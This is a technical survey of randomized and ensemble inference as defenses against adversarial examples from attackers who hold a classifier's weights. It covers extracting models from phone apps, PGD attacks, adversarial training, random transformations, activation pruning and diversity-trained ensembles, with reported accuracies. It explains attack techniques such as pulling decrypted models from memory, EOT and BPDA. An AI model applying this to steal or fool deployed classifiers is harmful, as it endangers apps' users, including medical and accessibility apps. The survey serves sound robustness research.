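# Randomized and ensemble inference as defenses against attackers who hold the model's weights

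## Background: copied models, adversarial examples and randomized classifiers

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label. Training sets its weights, the millions of numbers that determine the label. The function is normally deterministic, so the same picture always gets the same label. Randomized inference makes a random change each time the model runs, such as adding noise to the picture or switching off part of the network, so the same picture may get different labels on different runs. Ensemble inference uses several models and either combines their answers or picks one model to answer. Researchers have proposed both as defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model mislabel them. Such defenses are hardest to build when the attacker has a copy of the model.

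### How the weights get out

A company that ships a model inside an app gives the file to everyone who installs the app, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the weights there. The simplest way to steal a model from an app is to download the app, unpack it with a standard tool, and search the folders for the file names that machine-learning frameworks use. Encrypting the file offers limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it, and an attacker who runs the app on his own phone can copy the decrypted model out of memory. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, add a third route, side channels such as power draw and cache timing, which mostly reveal a model's architecture.

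Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tested how many models they could extract from Android apps by unpacking the apps and reading their memory. They crawled 63,121 Google Play apps in categories where computer vision is common and found 403 that ship models in TFLite, Google's format for phones. Those apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The researchers extracted all the unencrypted models and 19 of the encrypted ones, including the models behind a skin-cancer app and an obstacle detector for visually impaired people, each in about a minute. The 21 encrypted models were in at most 21 apps, so at least 382 of the 403 apps left every model found in them unencrypted. The true rate of protection is probably higher, because the search relied on keywords and file names and would have missed well-hidden models.

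An older, larger count in *SoK*, a survey of model theft by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), suggests the same. They ran an extraction tool over about 210,000 Android packages and got usable files for 48.81% of the models it detected, or 33.83% after removing duplicates. They also tried to read ten encrypted models out of memory but recovered none in full. Some of the apps blocked instrumentation, and some banking apps would not start the model without a local bank account. So encryption offers some protection, at least against an attacker with ordinary tools and limited patience.

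Operating systems also ship with models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files, mostly from Apple's publicly distributed system software, and classed 368 as exposing learned parameters in plain form. They also found that the copies of one text-message filter in the iPhone software, in the iPad software and on a test device were byte-for-byte identical. When the researchers inserted invisible characters into messages, all three copies gave bit-identical outputs. Anything an attacker learns from one copy of a deterministic model will hold on every device that has the same file. Randomized inference is an attempt to stop attackers from applying what they learn from one copy to the others.

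### What a copy is worth

In this report, a weight-holder is an attacker who has the model's weights, its architecture and the code that runs it, including the code of any defense. The literature also uses the term "white-box attacker". A weight-holder can compute exact gradients, which show how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the model's error. He can also run unlimited trials on his own hardware, where no server limits or logs his queries. For example, he can test a million altered pictures and send out only the one that works.

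Phone formats slightly hinder an attacker who has the model file. A TFLite file supports inference but not backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. But the file still contains the model's weights and structure, which an attacker can use to rebuild a version that supports backpropagation. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automated tool, REOM, converted 92.6% of 244 real TFLite models in this way. Attacks on the rebuilt models succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for attacks that worked from a similar substitute model, and the difference is a fair measure of how much the weights help an attacker.

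The weights do not give him control over what the victim's device receives. The *SoK* survey of phone attacks treats delivery as the main practical difficulty, since users normally decide what their cameras and apps take in. Delivery is easy when the attacker can send the input himself, as with a message meant to slip past a spam filter, or when the device is his own and the model is there to restrain him. Nor does he necessarily know the random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, adopted the usual convention, under which the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn at test time. (Whether that convention survives on a device the attacker controls depends on who supplies the random numbers.)

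Research on phone models includes little work on defending against this attacker. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 attack papers and 44 defense papers on on-device inference. About a third of the attack papers involved adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers aimed to stop them. The review may exaggerate this gap because, apart from general words for "defense", the researchers searched for terms like trusted execution and obfuscation, not adversarial robustness. Still, the evidence on randomized defenses comes mainly from research benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, and much less from shipped apps.

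### Adversarial examples and how an attacker computes them

Take a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. An adversarial example is a picture $x' = x + \delta$ that the model mislabels although the change $\delta$ is small. "Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$: the attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most $\epsilon$. Two norms dominate:

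$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures. With brightness values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.031, about 8 steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image, and it lets the attacker shift every value in the picture by that much at once. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so using the whole budget produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is tighter in total, but the attacker may spend all of it on one pixel. Robustness figures for different norms or different budgets therefore don't compare, and papers sometimes normalize the $\ell_2$ norm differently as well. (Athalye and colleagues divide by the number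 of pixels.)

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the altered picture after $t$ steps, starting from $x$ or from a random point near it, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ has one entry per value in the picture, and the sign function reduces each entry to $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. The step size is $\alpha$. After each step, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the picture within the budget by clipping every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the legal range from 0 to 1.

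The sign function comes from maximizing a linear approximation of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum has 3,072 terms for even a tiny picture, so changes too slight to notice can add up to a large effect on the output. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the same reasoning gives a step along $g / \|g\|_2$, and the projection scales $\delta$ down to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer.

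The approximation holds only near the current point, so the attack takes many small steps. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack, and argued that iterating matters far more than the choice of optimizer. PGD needs a useful gradient, so a defense that spoils the gradient can make PGD fail without making the model more robust. Much of the dispute over randomness is about whether it makes models more robust or only makes PGD fail.

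### Adversarial training, the deterministic baseline

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the attacks. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change within the budget, and the outer minimization is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the average loss low despite such changes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so for each batch of training pictures the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the altered pictures. The extra computation all happens during training. On the phone the finished model runs once per picture like any other, and the defense doesn't rely on secrecy, so giving the attacker the weights doesn't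 undermine it. In tests that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, an adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, while ordinary training of a standard network reached 95% on unaltered pictures. Later adversarially trained models do considerably better. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against $\ell_\infty$ changes alone gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms. A randomized defense that needs ten model runs per picture has to beat adversarial training, or add to its protection, to justify the extra battery use.

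### When the answer is a distribution

Write a randomized classifier as $f_\theta(x, r)$, where $r$ is the random draw. For a given input, each label $c$ then has a probability of being the answer:

$$p_c(x) = \Pr_r\big[f_\theta(x, r) = c\big]$$

A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one of the output probabilities is 1. These probabilities are easy to confuse with the confidence scores that ordinary classifiers produce. A deterministic model that is 70% confident in "cat" returns "cat" every time, whereas a randomized model with $p_{\text{cat}}(x) = 0.7$ returns something else in three runs out of ten on average.

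Success for the attacker now comes in degrees, and it matters what he is after:

- **Lowering average accuracy.** He wants $p_y(x')$, the probability of the correct label, to be low on average over many inputs. Robust accuracy for a randomized model is this average.
- **Changing the majority answer.** He wants some wrong label to become more probable than the correct one, $p_c(x') > p_y(x')$, so that a vote over many draws goes to the wrong label.
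- **Succeeding once.** He can submit the input $k$ times and needs one error. If the draws are independent, his chance is $1 - p_y(x')^k$.

Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.9. The classifier is still right 90% of the time on that input, which looks like a decent defense, and a majority vote over many draws would almost always return the right label. But a spammer who can resend the message 22 times has about a 0.9 probability of getting it past the filter at least once. A deterministic filter that classified the message correctly would have stopped all 22 copies. Suppose instead that a stronger attack leaves the correct label at 0.45 and one wrong label at 0.55. A single draw is still right almost half the time, but a vote over a few hundred draws is nearly always wrong. Voting favors the more probable label, so it helps the defender only if the correct label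 is still ahead after the attack, and otherwise helps the attacker. Robust accuracy measures only the average, which may be the wrong measure for a lock or filter that an attacker can try repeatedly.

The random draw can enter the computation at several points:

- **At the input.** The device applies a random change $t$, such as a resize or a crop, and computes $f_\theta(t(x))$.
- **In the activations.** One or more layers inside the network add noise to their outputs, or drop some of them, differently on each run.
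- **In the choice of model.** The device stores several models, picks number $i$ at random, and returns $f_{\theta_i}(x)$.
- **As noise followed by a vote.** The device makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise $\eta$ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label, which estimates $\arg\max_c \Pr_\eta[f_\theta(x+\eta) = c]$.

Some related defenses use no new randomness at inference. A deterministic ensemble always combines the same models in the same way, and a secret-key transformation changes every input using the same key, which the defender picks in advance and hides.

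Proponents of random inputs and random activations argue that an attacker cannot tune a perturbation precisely to a computation that changes on every run. Proponents of using several models argue that a perturbation that fools one will often fail on another, especially if the defender trains them to differ. Supporters of randomized smoothing, which adds noise and then takes a vote, want a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the answer, so that they need not predict future attacks. Supporters of secret keys assume the weights will leak and try to keep a small key secret. Critics of randomness reply that an attacker with the weights can attack the average over the random draws (a method called expectation over transformation), and that apparent robustness often just means the gradient was too noisy for a careless attack.

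## The case for random inputs and random activations

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, argued that iterative attacks such as PGD overfit their perturbations to one network. The perturbations exploit details of one exact computation and tend to fail when it changes, so a random change before each run should defeat most of them. Designers built many defenses on this idea between 2017 and 2019. Athalye and colleagues, among others, later re-attacked most of these defenses, so the accuracies below are only what the designers claimed at the time.

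### Mixed strategies

Game theory offers a second argument. Suppose a device can process a picture in two ways, A and B, and the attacker has one perturbation that fools A and another that fools B. If the device always uses A, a weight-holder knows this and always wins. If the device flips a coin after the picture arrives, either perturbation works only half the time. Game theorists call a random choice of this kind a mixed strategy. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, wrote the contest as a zero-sum game:

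$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\rho}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi,\; \delta \sim \rho}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta,\, r),\, y)\big]$$

The defender picks $\pi$, a distribution over random draws $r$. The attacker sees $\pi$ but not the draw, and picks $\rho$, a distribution over perturbations $\delta$ within his budget. In such a game, the defender generally does best by randomizing.

The coin doesn't help, though, if a third perturbation fools both A and B. Supporters of randomness rely on such perturbations being rare or hard to find. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argue in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that the attacker has to change the answer for a whole distribution of pictures, which is harder than changing it for one. The game also leaves open which distribution the defender should use. Theorems on that question, such as those of Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021)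 in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, concern mixtures of classifiers, and the designers of the schemes below mostly chose their randomness by experiment.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues scale each 299-by-299 picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels a side, then pad it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at a random position. A picture with side $s$ fits in $(331-s+1)^2$ positions, so the number of possible results is

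$$\sum_{s=299}^{330} (331-s+1)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The network needs no retraining. The researchers tested four networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only photographs that all four classified correctly. The random step lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%.

The researchers then tried three attackers, all of whom had the weights. The first didn't know about the randomization and attacked the plain network. The second knew the ranges of sizes and positions but attacked only one placement, with the picture unscaled and centered. The third attacked 21 placements at once, and the researchers tested this attack on 500 pictures. Attacking all 12,528 placements would be stronger still, but they considered that computationally impossible. The table gives the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, under three attacks. FGSM,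 the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, here 10 on the 256-step scale. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) both search over many steps for a small $\ell_2$ change that produces a wrong label, so they have no fixed budget.

| Attack | Plain network | Randomized, attacker unaware | Randomized, one placement attacked | Randomized, 21 placements attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
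| FGSM, $\epsilon=10$ | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The 98% figures are high partly because of the attacks used. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels, so it leaves the picture barely on the wrong side, where a slight disturbance can push it back. C&W also tries to keep the change small. FGSM makes the largest change it is allowed, and randomization helped much less against it. The defenders should also have worried about the last column, where attacking 21 placements, under 0.2% of the total, cut accuracy under C&W from 97% to 63%. A network that had already been through a form of adversarial training did better. With randomization, it kept 86.1% accuracy under C&W and 87.9% under FGSM, even against the attacker with 21 placements.

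The best evidence for the overfitting argument comes from a smaller experiment in which Xie and colleagues scaled pictures to 330 pixels, leaving only four possible positions on the 331-pixel canvas. They ran C&W against three of the positions and tested the results on the fourth. Inception-v3 got 0.8% right at the attacked positions and 70.2% at the fourth. When they instead enlarged attacked pictures by one pixel, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. Other random changes helped much less. Random brightness raised accuracy under C&W only to 34.5%, presumably because it doesn't move any part of the perturbation.

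Xie and colleagues also entered the defense in a public contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Their entry used the adversarially trained network and averaged 30 random draws per picture. It scored 0.924 and came second of 107. Adversarial training of the same kind without the randomization scored 0.773 and came 56th. The contest ran every defense on the same attack pictures, so the score measures protection against attacks in general rather than against someone who had studied this defense.

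### Cropping, reconstruction and quilting

Guo and colleagues wanted to remove the perturbation from the picture altogether. They tested five transformations, three of them random:

- **Cropping and rescaling.** The device takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 picture, enlarges each to full size, and averages the network's predictions.
- **Total variance minimization.** The device discards each pixel with probability 0.5, then solves for the smoothest picture that agrees with the remaining pixels. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels removes fine detail, including much of the perturbation.
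- **Image quilting.** The device rebuilds the picture out of 5-by-5 patches from a database of a million clean ones. For each patch of the input it finds the ten most similar clean patches and uses one of them at random. The final picture contains no pixel that the attacker touched, although he still influences which patches the device picks.

The last two are also hard to differentiate, which Guo and colleagues counted as a strength. They contrasted this with adversarial training, which leaves the network differentiable and so open to gradient attacks.

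Their attacker had the weights but didn't know about the transformations. The attacker's changes could average 6% of a picture's $\ell_2$ norm, which is its length when treated as one long vector. The researchers retrained a network for each transformation and attacked it with FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. Depending on the attack, accuracy was 41–50% with cropping, 31–48% with total variance minimization and 31–40% with quilting. On unaltered pictures, these networks got 65–70% right, compared with about 76% for the undefended one. A network trained on adversarial examples got 80% on unaltered pictures and 69% under FGSM, but only 5% under iterated FGSM and 2% under DeepFool.

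That comparison favors the transformations. As Guo and colleagues acknowledged, the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of the transformation defense. The adversarially trained network had also been trained only on single-step FGSM examples, which is weaker than training on PGD examples. An attacker who holds the weights would know about the transformations, so these results are little evidence of how well the defense would work against him.

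### Pruning activations at random

Dhillon and colleagues moved the randomness inside the network. Their method, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of each layer's activations (the numbers it passes to the next layer) and favors keeping the large ones. If a layer's activations are $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the device makes $m$ draws with replacement, picking activation $j$ each time with probability

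$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

An activation that never comes up becomes zero. The chance that activation $j$ comes up at least once is $1-(1-p_j)^m$, and the device divides each survivor by that chance:

$$\tilde h_j = \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^m}.$$

If a layer's activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and pruning uses four draws, the 4 survives with probability 0.87 and is rescaled to 4.6, while the 1 survives with probability 0.34 and is rescaled to 2.9. This rescaling keeps each activation's average at its original value, but later layers are nonlinear, so the network's final output can still shift. On CIFAR-10, with as many draws as activations, pruning lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%.

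Unlike Guo and colleagues, Dhillon and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the random process. The attacker runs the pruned network many times to estimate the average gradient, then steps along the sign of that average. The researchers tested an iterated attack with 10 random runs per step, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 on the 256-step scale. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 31.0%, while the pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy.

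A simpler attack lowered accuracy further, to 50.8%. The attacker computed his perturbation on the ordinary network and used it against the pruned one. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterated attacks on the random network are noisier and need far more computing power: one gradient computation for 512 pictures took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs. But an attacker who holds the weights can run both attacks and use the better one, so the paper's evidence supports a robust accuracy of at most 50.8%. The result also suggests that ten runs per step were too few. In a separate test with the single-step attack, more runs did lower accuracy, though even with 1,000 runs the pruned network remained more accurate than the ordinary one at budgets of 1 and 2.

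Dhillon and colleagues also applied pruning to an adversarially trained network. Pruning made little difference at small budgets but added about 8 percentage points at budgets of 16 and 32.

I find their failed alternatives more informative than the headline figure, since the mixed-strategy argument should apply to them too.

They tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights and activations, and multiplying both by random factors. None of these made the network more robust, and neither did dropout, a standard training technique that switches off activations with equal probability. They wrote that it was an open question why pruning worked when other randomness didn't. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) collects several explanations for the reported gains from randomness: it may smooth out the winding parts of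 the boundary between labels, act like an ensemble, or present a moving target.

### A barrage of weak transformations

By 2019, researchers knew that attackers could defeat a defense that used one or a few random transformations. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) responded by combining many of them in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defense, BaRT, has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, zooms, color shifts and denoising. For each picture, the device chooses up to ten, applies them in random order, and draws new random settings for each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts $n!/(n-k)!$ ordered ways to pick $k$ transformations from $n$. For ten out of 25, that is about 12 trillion, not counting the different settings.

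The team always defeated each transformation when it was used alone, so the whole case depends on combining them. Their attacker also knew much more than Guo's. He ran PGD, averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step (EOT), and replaced transformations that have no useful gradient with neural networks trained to imitate them (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). Sitawarin and colleagues describe this as the state-of-the-art attack of its time.

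The team's NVIDIA post, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, reports accuracy under attack on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet50 got 0% right, an adversarially trained Inception v3 got 1.5%, and ResNet50 with BaRT got 16% with five transformations and 36% with ten. The team's claimed 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. BaRT lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65%. The post doesn't state how large the perturbations were for the 36% result, though Raff and colleagues say they tested perturbations as large as $\epsilon = 32$. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong label never succeeded against ten transformations.

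The team checked whether the attack was making progress by comparing the directions of its successive steps. The average absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.28 without transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single perturbation could work under so many different transformations. But the steps would also be nearly perpendicular if such a perturbation existed and 40 draws were too few to reveal its direction.

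They also argued that attacking the defense takes far more computing than running it. Several transformations take a few hundred milliseconds per picture, while all the attacks in the evaluation took almost a year of computing on NVIDIA's DGX servers. The team compared this to cryptography, where a defense need only make an attack require too much computing to attempt. However, the year covers the whole evaluation, and an attacker may need to attack only one picture.

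### Training with the randomness

Unlike resizing and pruning, stronger noise usually can't be added to a network that has already been trained. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at test time reduced a network's accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored its accuracy, and a noise level of 0.07 then made it more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. This may partly explain Dhillon's failures with noise, since those networks were trained without it.

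*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) proposes a noise layer that adds a fresh random vector to its input and can go anywhere in a network. Each draw gives a slightly different model, so one set of weights acts as an unlimited ensemble. The noise layer needs no extra memory, which makes it attractive for phones, whereas storing 100 separate copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, would take 24 GB.

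The designer still has to decide how much noise to use. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training decide. Each chosen value $v_i$, normally a weight, becomes

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ reflects the spread of the values in that layer and $\alpha_i$ is a learned coefficient. In the default version, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), all the weights in a layer share one coefficient. Rakin and colleagues learn the coefficients and the weights together through adversarial training, and report better robustness against PGD, FGSM and C&W as well as attacks that don't use the network's gradients. Because adversarial training is part of the method, its robust accuracy means little without the same training minus the noise as a comparison. Other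 designs in this family draw some of a layer's filters at random, or choose at random among ways of normalizing its outputs, and train the rest of the network to cope.

Training with randomness can weaken the mixed-strategy argument. Dhillon and colleagues also trained networks with dropout and left it on at test time, but found no added robustness. They suspected that dropout training pushes every random version of the network toward the same behavior. That agreement keeps the answers accurate but makes it more likely that one perturbation fools all the versions.

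*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) randomizes the scores a model reports, to mislead attackers who can only send queries and read the scores. It tests the defense against attackers who average up to 100 queries per step, and reports that it held up better than three earlier randomized defenses. But the defense multiplies all the scores by one positive number, which leaves the top label unchanged, and an attacker who holds the weights can compute the original scores. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) gets its randomness from running a graphics chip at too low a voltage during training. Inference stays deterministic, so an attacker with the weights can attack the finished model with ordinary PGD.

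## The case for using several models

Separately trained models share no weights, so their mistakes may differ more than those of one network under different random draws. A deterministic ensemble averages the models' outputs or takes a vote, which protects the device if no single perturbation fools most of them. A randomized ensemble picks one model at random for each picture, so the attacker doesn't know which one he has to fool. With five models of the same size, either ensemble takes five times the storage of a single model. The deterministic ensemble also has to run all five models on each picture, while the randomized one runs only one.

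A single pass through one randomly chosen network is somewhat less accurate than averaging the outputs of several. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Individually, the networks mislabeled 8.3%, 8.5% and 8.7% of clean test pictures, while their averaged output mislabeled 6.8%. A device that drew one of the three at random would mislabel about 8.5%.

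### Why one perturbation fools many models

An adversarial perturbation computed on one model often fools another trained separately, a property called transfer. Attackers who lack the weights rely on transfer when they train a surrogate on similar data, attack the surrogate, and send the results to the real model.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on an explanation of adversarial examples that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Some features of a picture mean something to people and survive small changes. Others, called non-robust features, are faint patterns that mean nothing to people but still predict the label in the training data, and a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse them. Networks learn non-robust features because these features raise accuracy. Two networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation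 that reverses them for one network often reverses them for the other.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes the same problem geometrically. Each model has a set of directions in which a small step fools it, and an attacker needs a direction that several members share to fool an ensemble. Ordinary training does nothing to limit the overlap between these sets, so researchers added terms to the training loss that penalize it.

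### Training the members to fail differently

Kariyappa and Qureshi's loss is the simplest. Let the ensemble have $K$ members with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and let $g_i = \nabla_x \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y)$ be the gradient of member $i$'s loss. If two members' gradients point the same way, one step hurts both. The cosine similarity $\cos(g_a, g_b)$ measures this, and it falls to $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The full training loss is

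$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y) \;+\; \gamma \,\log\!\! \sum_{1 \le a < b \le K}\!\! \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big).$$

The first term keeps each member accurate. The second, called the gradient alignment loss (GAL), smoothly approximates the largest gradient similarity between any two members, and its weight $\gamma$ is set to 0.5. With two members, GAL pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. With five, the gradients can't all be opposite, and the best possible result is a similarity of $-0.25$ for every pair.

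The experiments on gradient alignment loss (GAL) used five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and attacks computed on a surrogate ensemble with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. For one architecture, training with GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. The experiments did not include an attacker who had the ensemble's weights.

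Pang and colleagues work on the output labels instead. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets all the members agree on the correct label but makes them spread their remaining confidence over different wrong labels. Suppose three members each give a dog picture 70% for "dog". Ideally, the first would divide the other 30% among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. A perturbation that pushes the first member toward "frog" is then less likely to push the others there too. To measure this diversity, they take each member's scores for the wrong labels as a vector, scale the vectors to length one, and compute the squared volume they span, which is largest when the vectors are at right angles. Against attackers with the weights, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02, ADP raised a three-member ensemble's accuracy on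 CIFAR-10 from 6.6% to 30.4%, and training took only about 10% longer.

DVERGE targets the non-robust features themselves. To find the ones that member $j$ uses, the trainer slightly alters a picture of a car, for example, until one of $j$'s hidden layers responds as it would to a picture of a dog, though a person still sees a car. The trainer then teaches every other member to label the altered picture "car", so those members learn not to rely on the patterns that misled $j$. The trainer repeats this for each member. Clean accuracy falls less than under adversarial training because the members may still use non-robust features, as long as they use different ones.

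DVERGE reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members far more than ADP or GAL did. Yang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one member of a three-member ensemble and tried them on the others. Between 3% and 6% transferred with DVERGE, compared with 60–70% with ADP. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

### Low transfer and the attacker who has every member

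An attacker who holds the weights can run PGD on the loss of the whole ensemble instead of attacking one member and hoping that the result transfers. Suppose three members have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. To a first approximation, a step along one member's gradient raises only that member's loss, but a step of the same length along the sum of the three gradients raises every member's loss by $1/\sqrt{3}$ as much. To do the full damage to all three members, the attacker needs an $\ell_2$ perturbation about 1.7 times as long, and for nine such members he needs one three times as long. This kind of diversity makes the attack harder, but the required perturbation grows only with the square root of the number of models.

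Gradients at right angles may not even prevent transfer. *TRS* (2021) (for "transferability reduced smooth") points out that two models' boundaries can run almost side by side while their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, if the gradients change direction quickly. It gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack aimed at a particular wrong label fools both of two models, $F$ and $G$:

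$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean pictures, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's target label. $S$ is the largest cosine similarity between their gradients, $B$ limits the gradients' length, and $\beta$ limits how fast they change. The bound applies only to budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. Lowering $S$ reduces the bound, but a large $B$ or $\beta$ can make it useless. The TRS loss therefore penalizes the gradients' similarity and their length, which is measured at the worst point PGD can find near each picture.

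The same work compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD by an attacker with all the weights:

| Training method | What it separates | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Wrong labels | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | Gradient directions | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | Non-robust features | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without its smoothness term | Gradient directions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
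| TRS | Gradient directions, with smoothness | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The fourth row supports the argument about smoothness. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble in that row kept 56.1% accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack but none under PGD, so its gradients misled the weaker attack without making the ensemble robust. ADP also did much worse here than in Pang and colleagues' ten-step test.

All of these budgets are below the usual 0.031. At that budget, the adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues tested kept 47% accuracy. The evidence that diversity training works is therefore much stronger for attackers who lack the weights than for those who have them. Yang and colleagues call DVERGE's robustness to attackers with full access "still quite low" and recommend adding adversarial training. However, the two methods compete for the networks' capacity. The combination had higher clean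 accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better than adversarial training alone, but it did worse against large perturbations from an attacker with the weights.

### Drawing one model at random

The mixed-strategy argument for random inputs also applies to separate models, so a randomized ensemble can help even if every member is easy to fool. Suppose there are two models, and each has a perturbation that fools it but not the other. If the device runs the first model with probability $p$, an attacker who knows $p$ uses the perturbation more likely to work and succeeds with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. This probability is 1 if the device always runs the same model and reaches its minimum of 1/2 if both models are equally likely. With $K$ such models, choosing uniformly at random reduces the attacker's chance to $1/K$.

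Meunier and colleagues work through a case, presented here with cats and dogs as the labels, in which the models also make ordinary mistakes. Each picture is a point on a line. Half are cats at 0, a quarter are dogs at $-1$, and a quarter are dogs at $+1$. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Classifier A answers "dog" below $-1/2$ and classifier B answers "dog" above $1/2$, so each misses one group of dogs and has an error rate of 1/4 when nobody attacks.

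Against A alone, the attacker moves the cats to $-1$ and the dogs at $-1$ to 0, and every answer is wrong. The mirror-image attack works against B. If the device flips a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move all the dogs to 0, where both classifiers answer "cat". But he must move each cat either to $-1$, where only A errs, or to $+1$, where only B errs, so he fools the device on cats only half the time. The error rate falls from 1 to $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$.

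The mixture beats both A and B, but a classifier that always answered "cat" would do even better, with an error rate of 1/2. How much mixing helps depends on which single classifiers the defender could have used instead.

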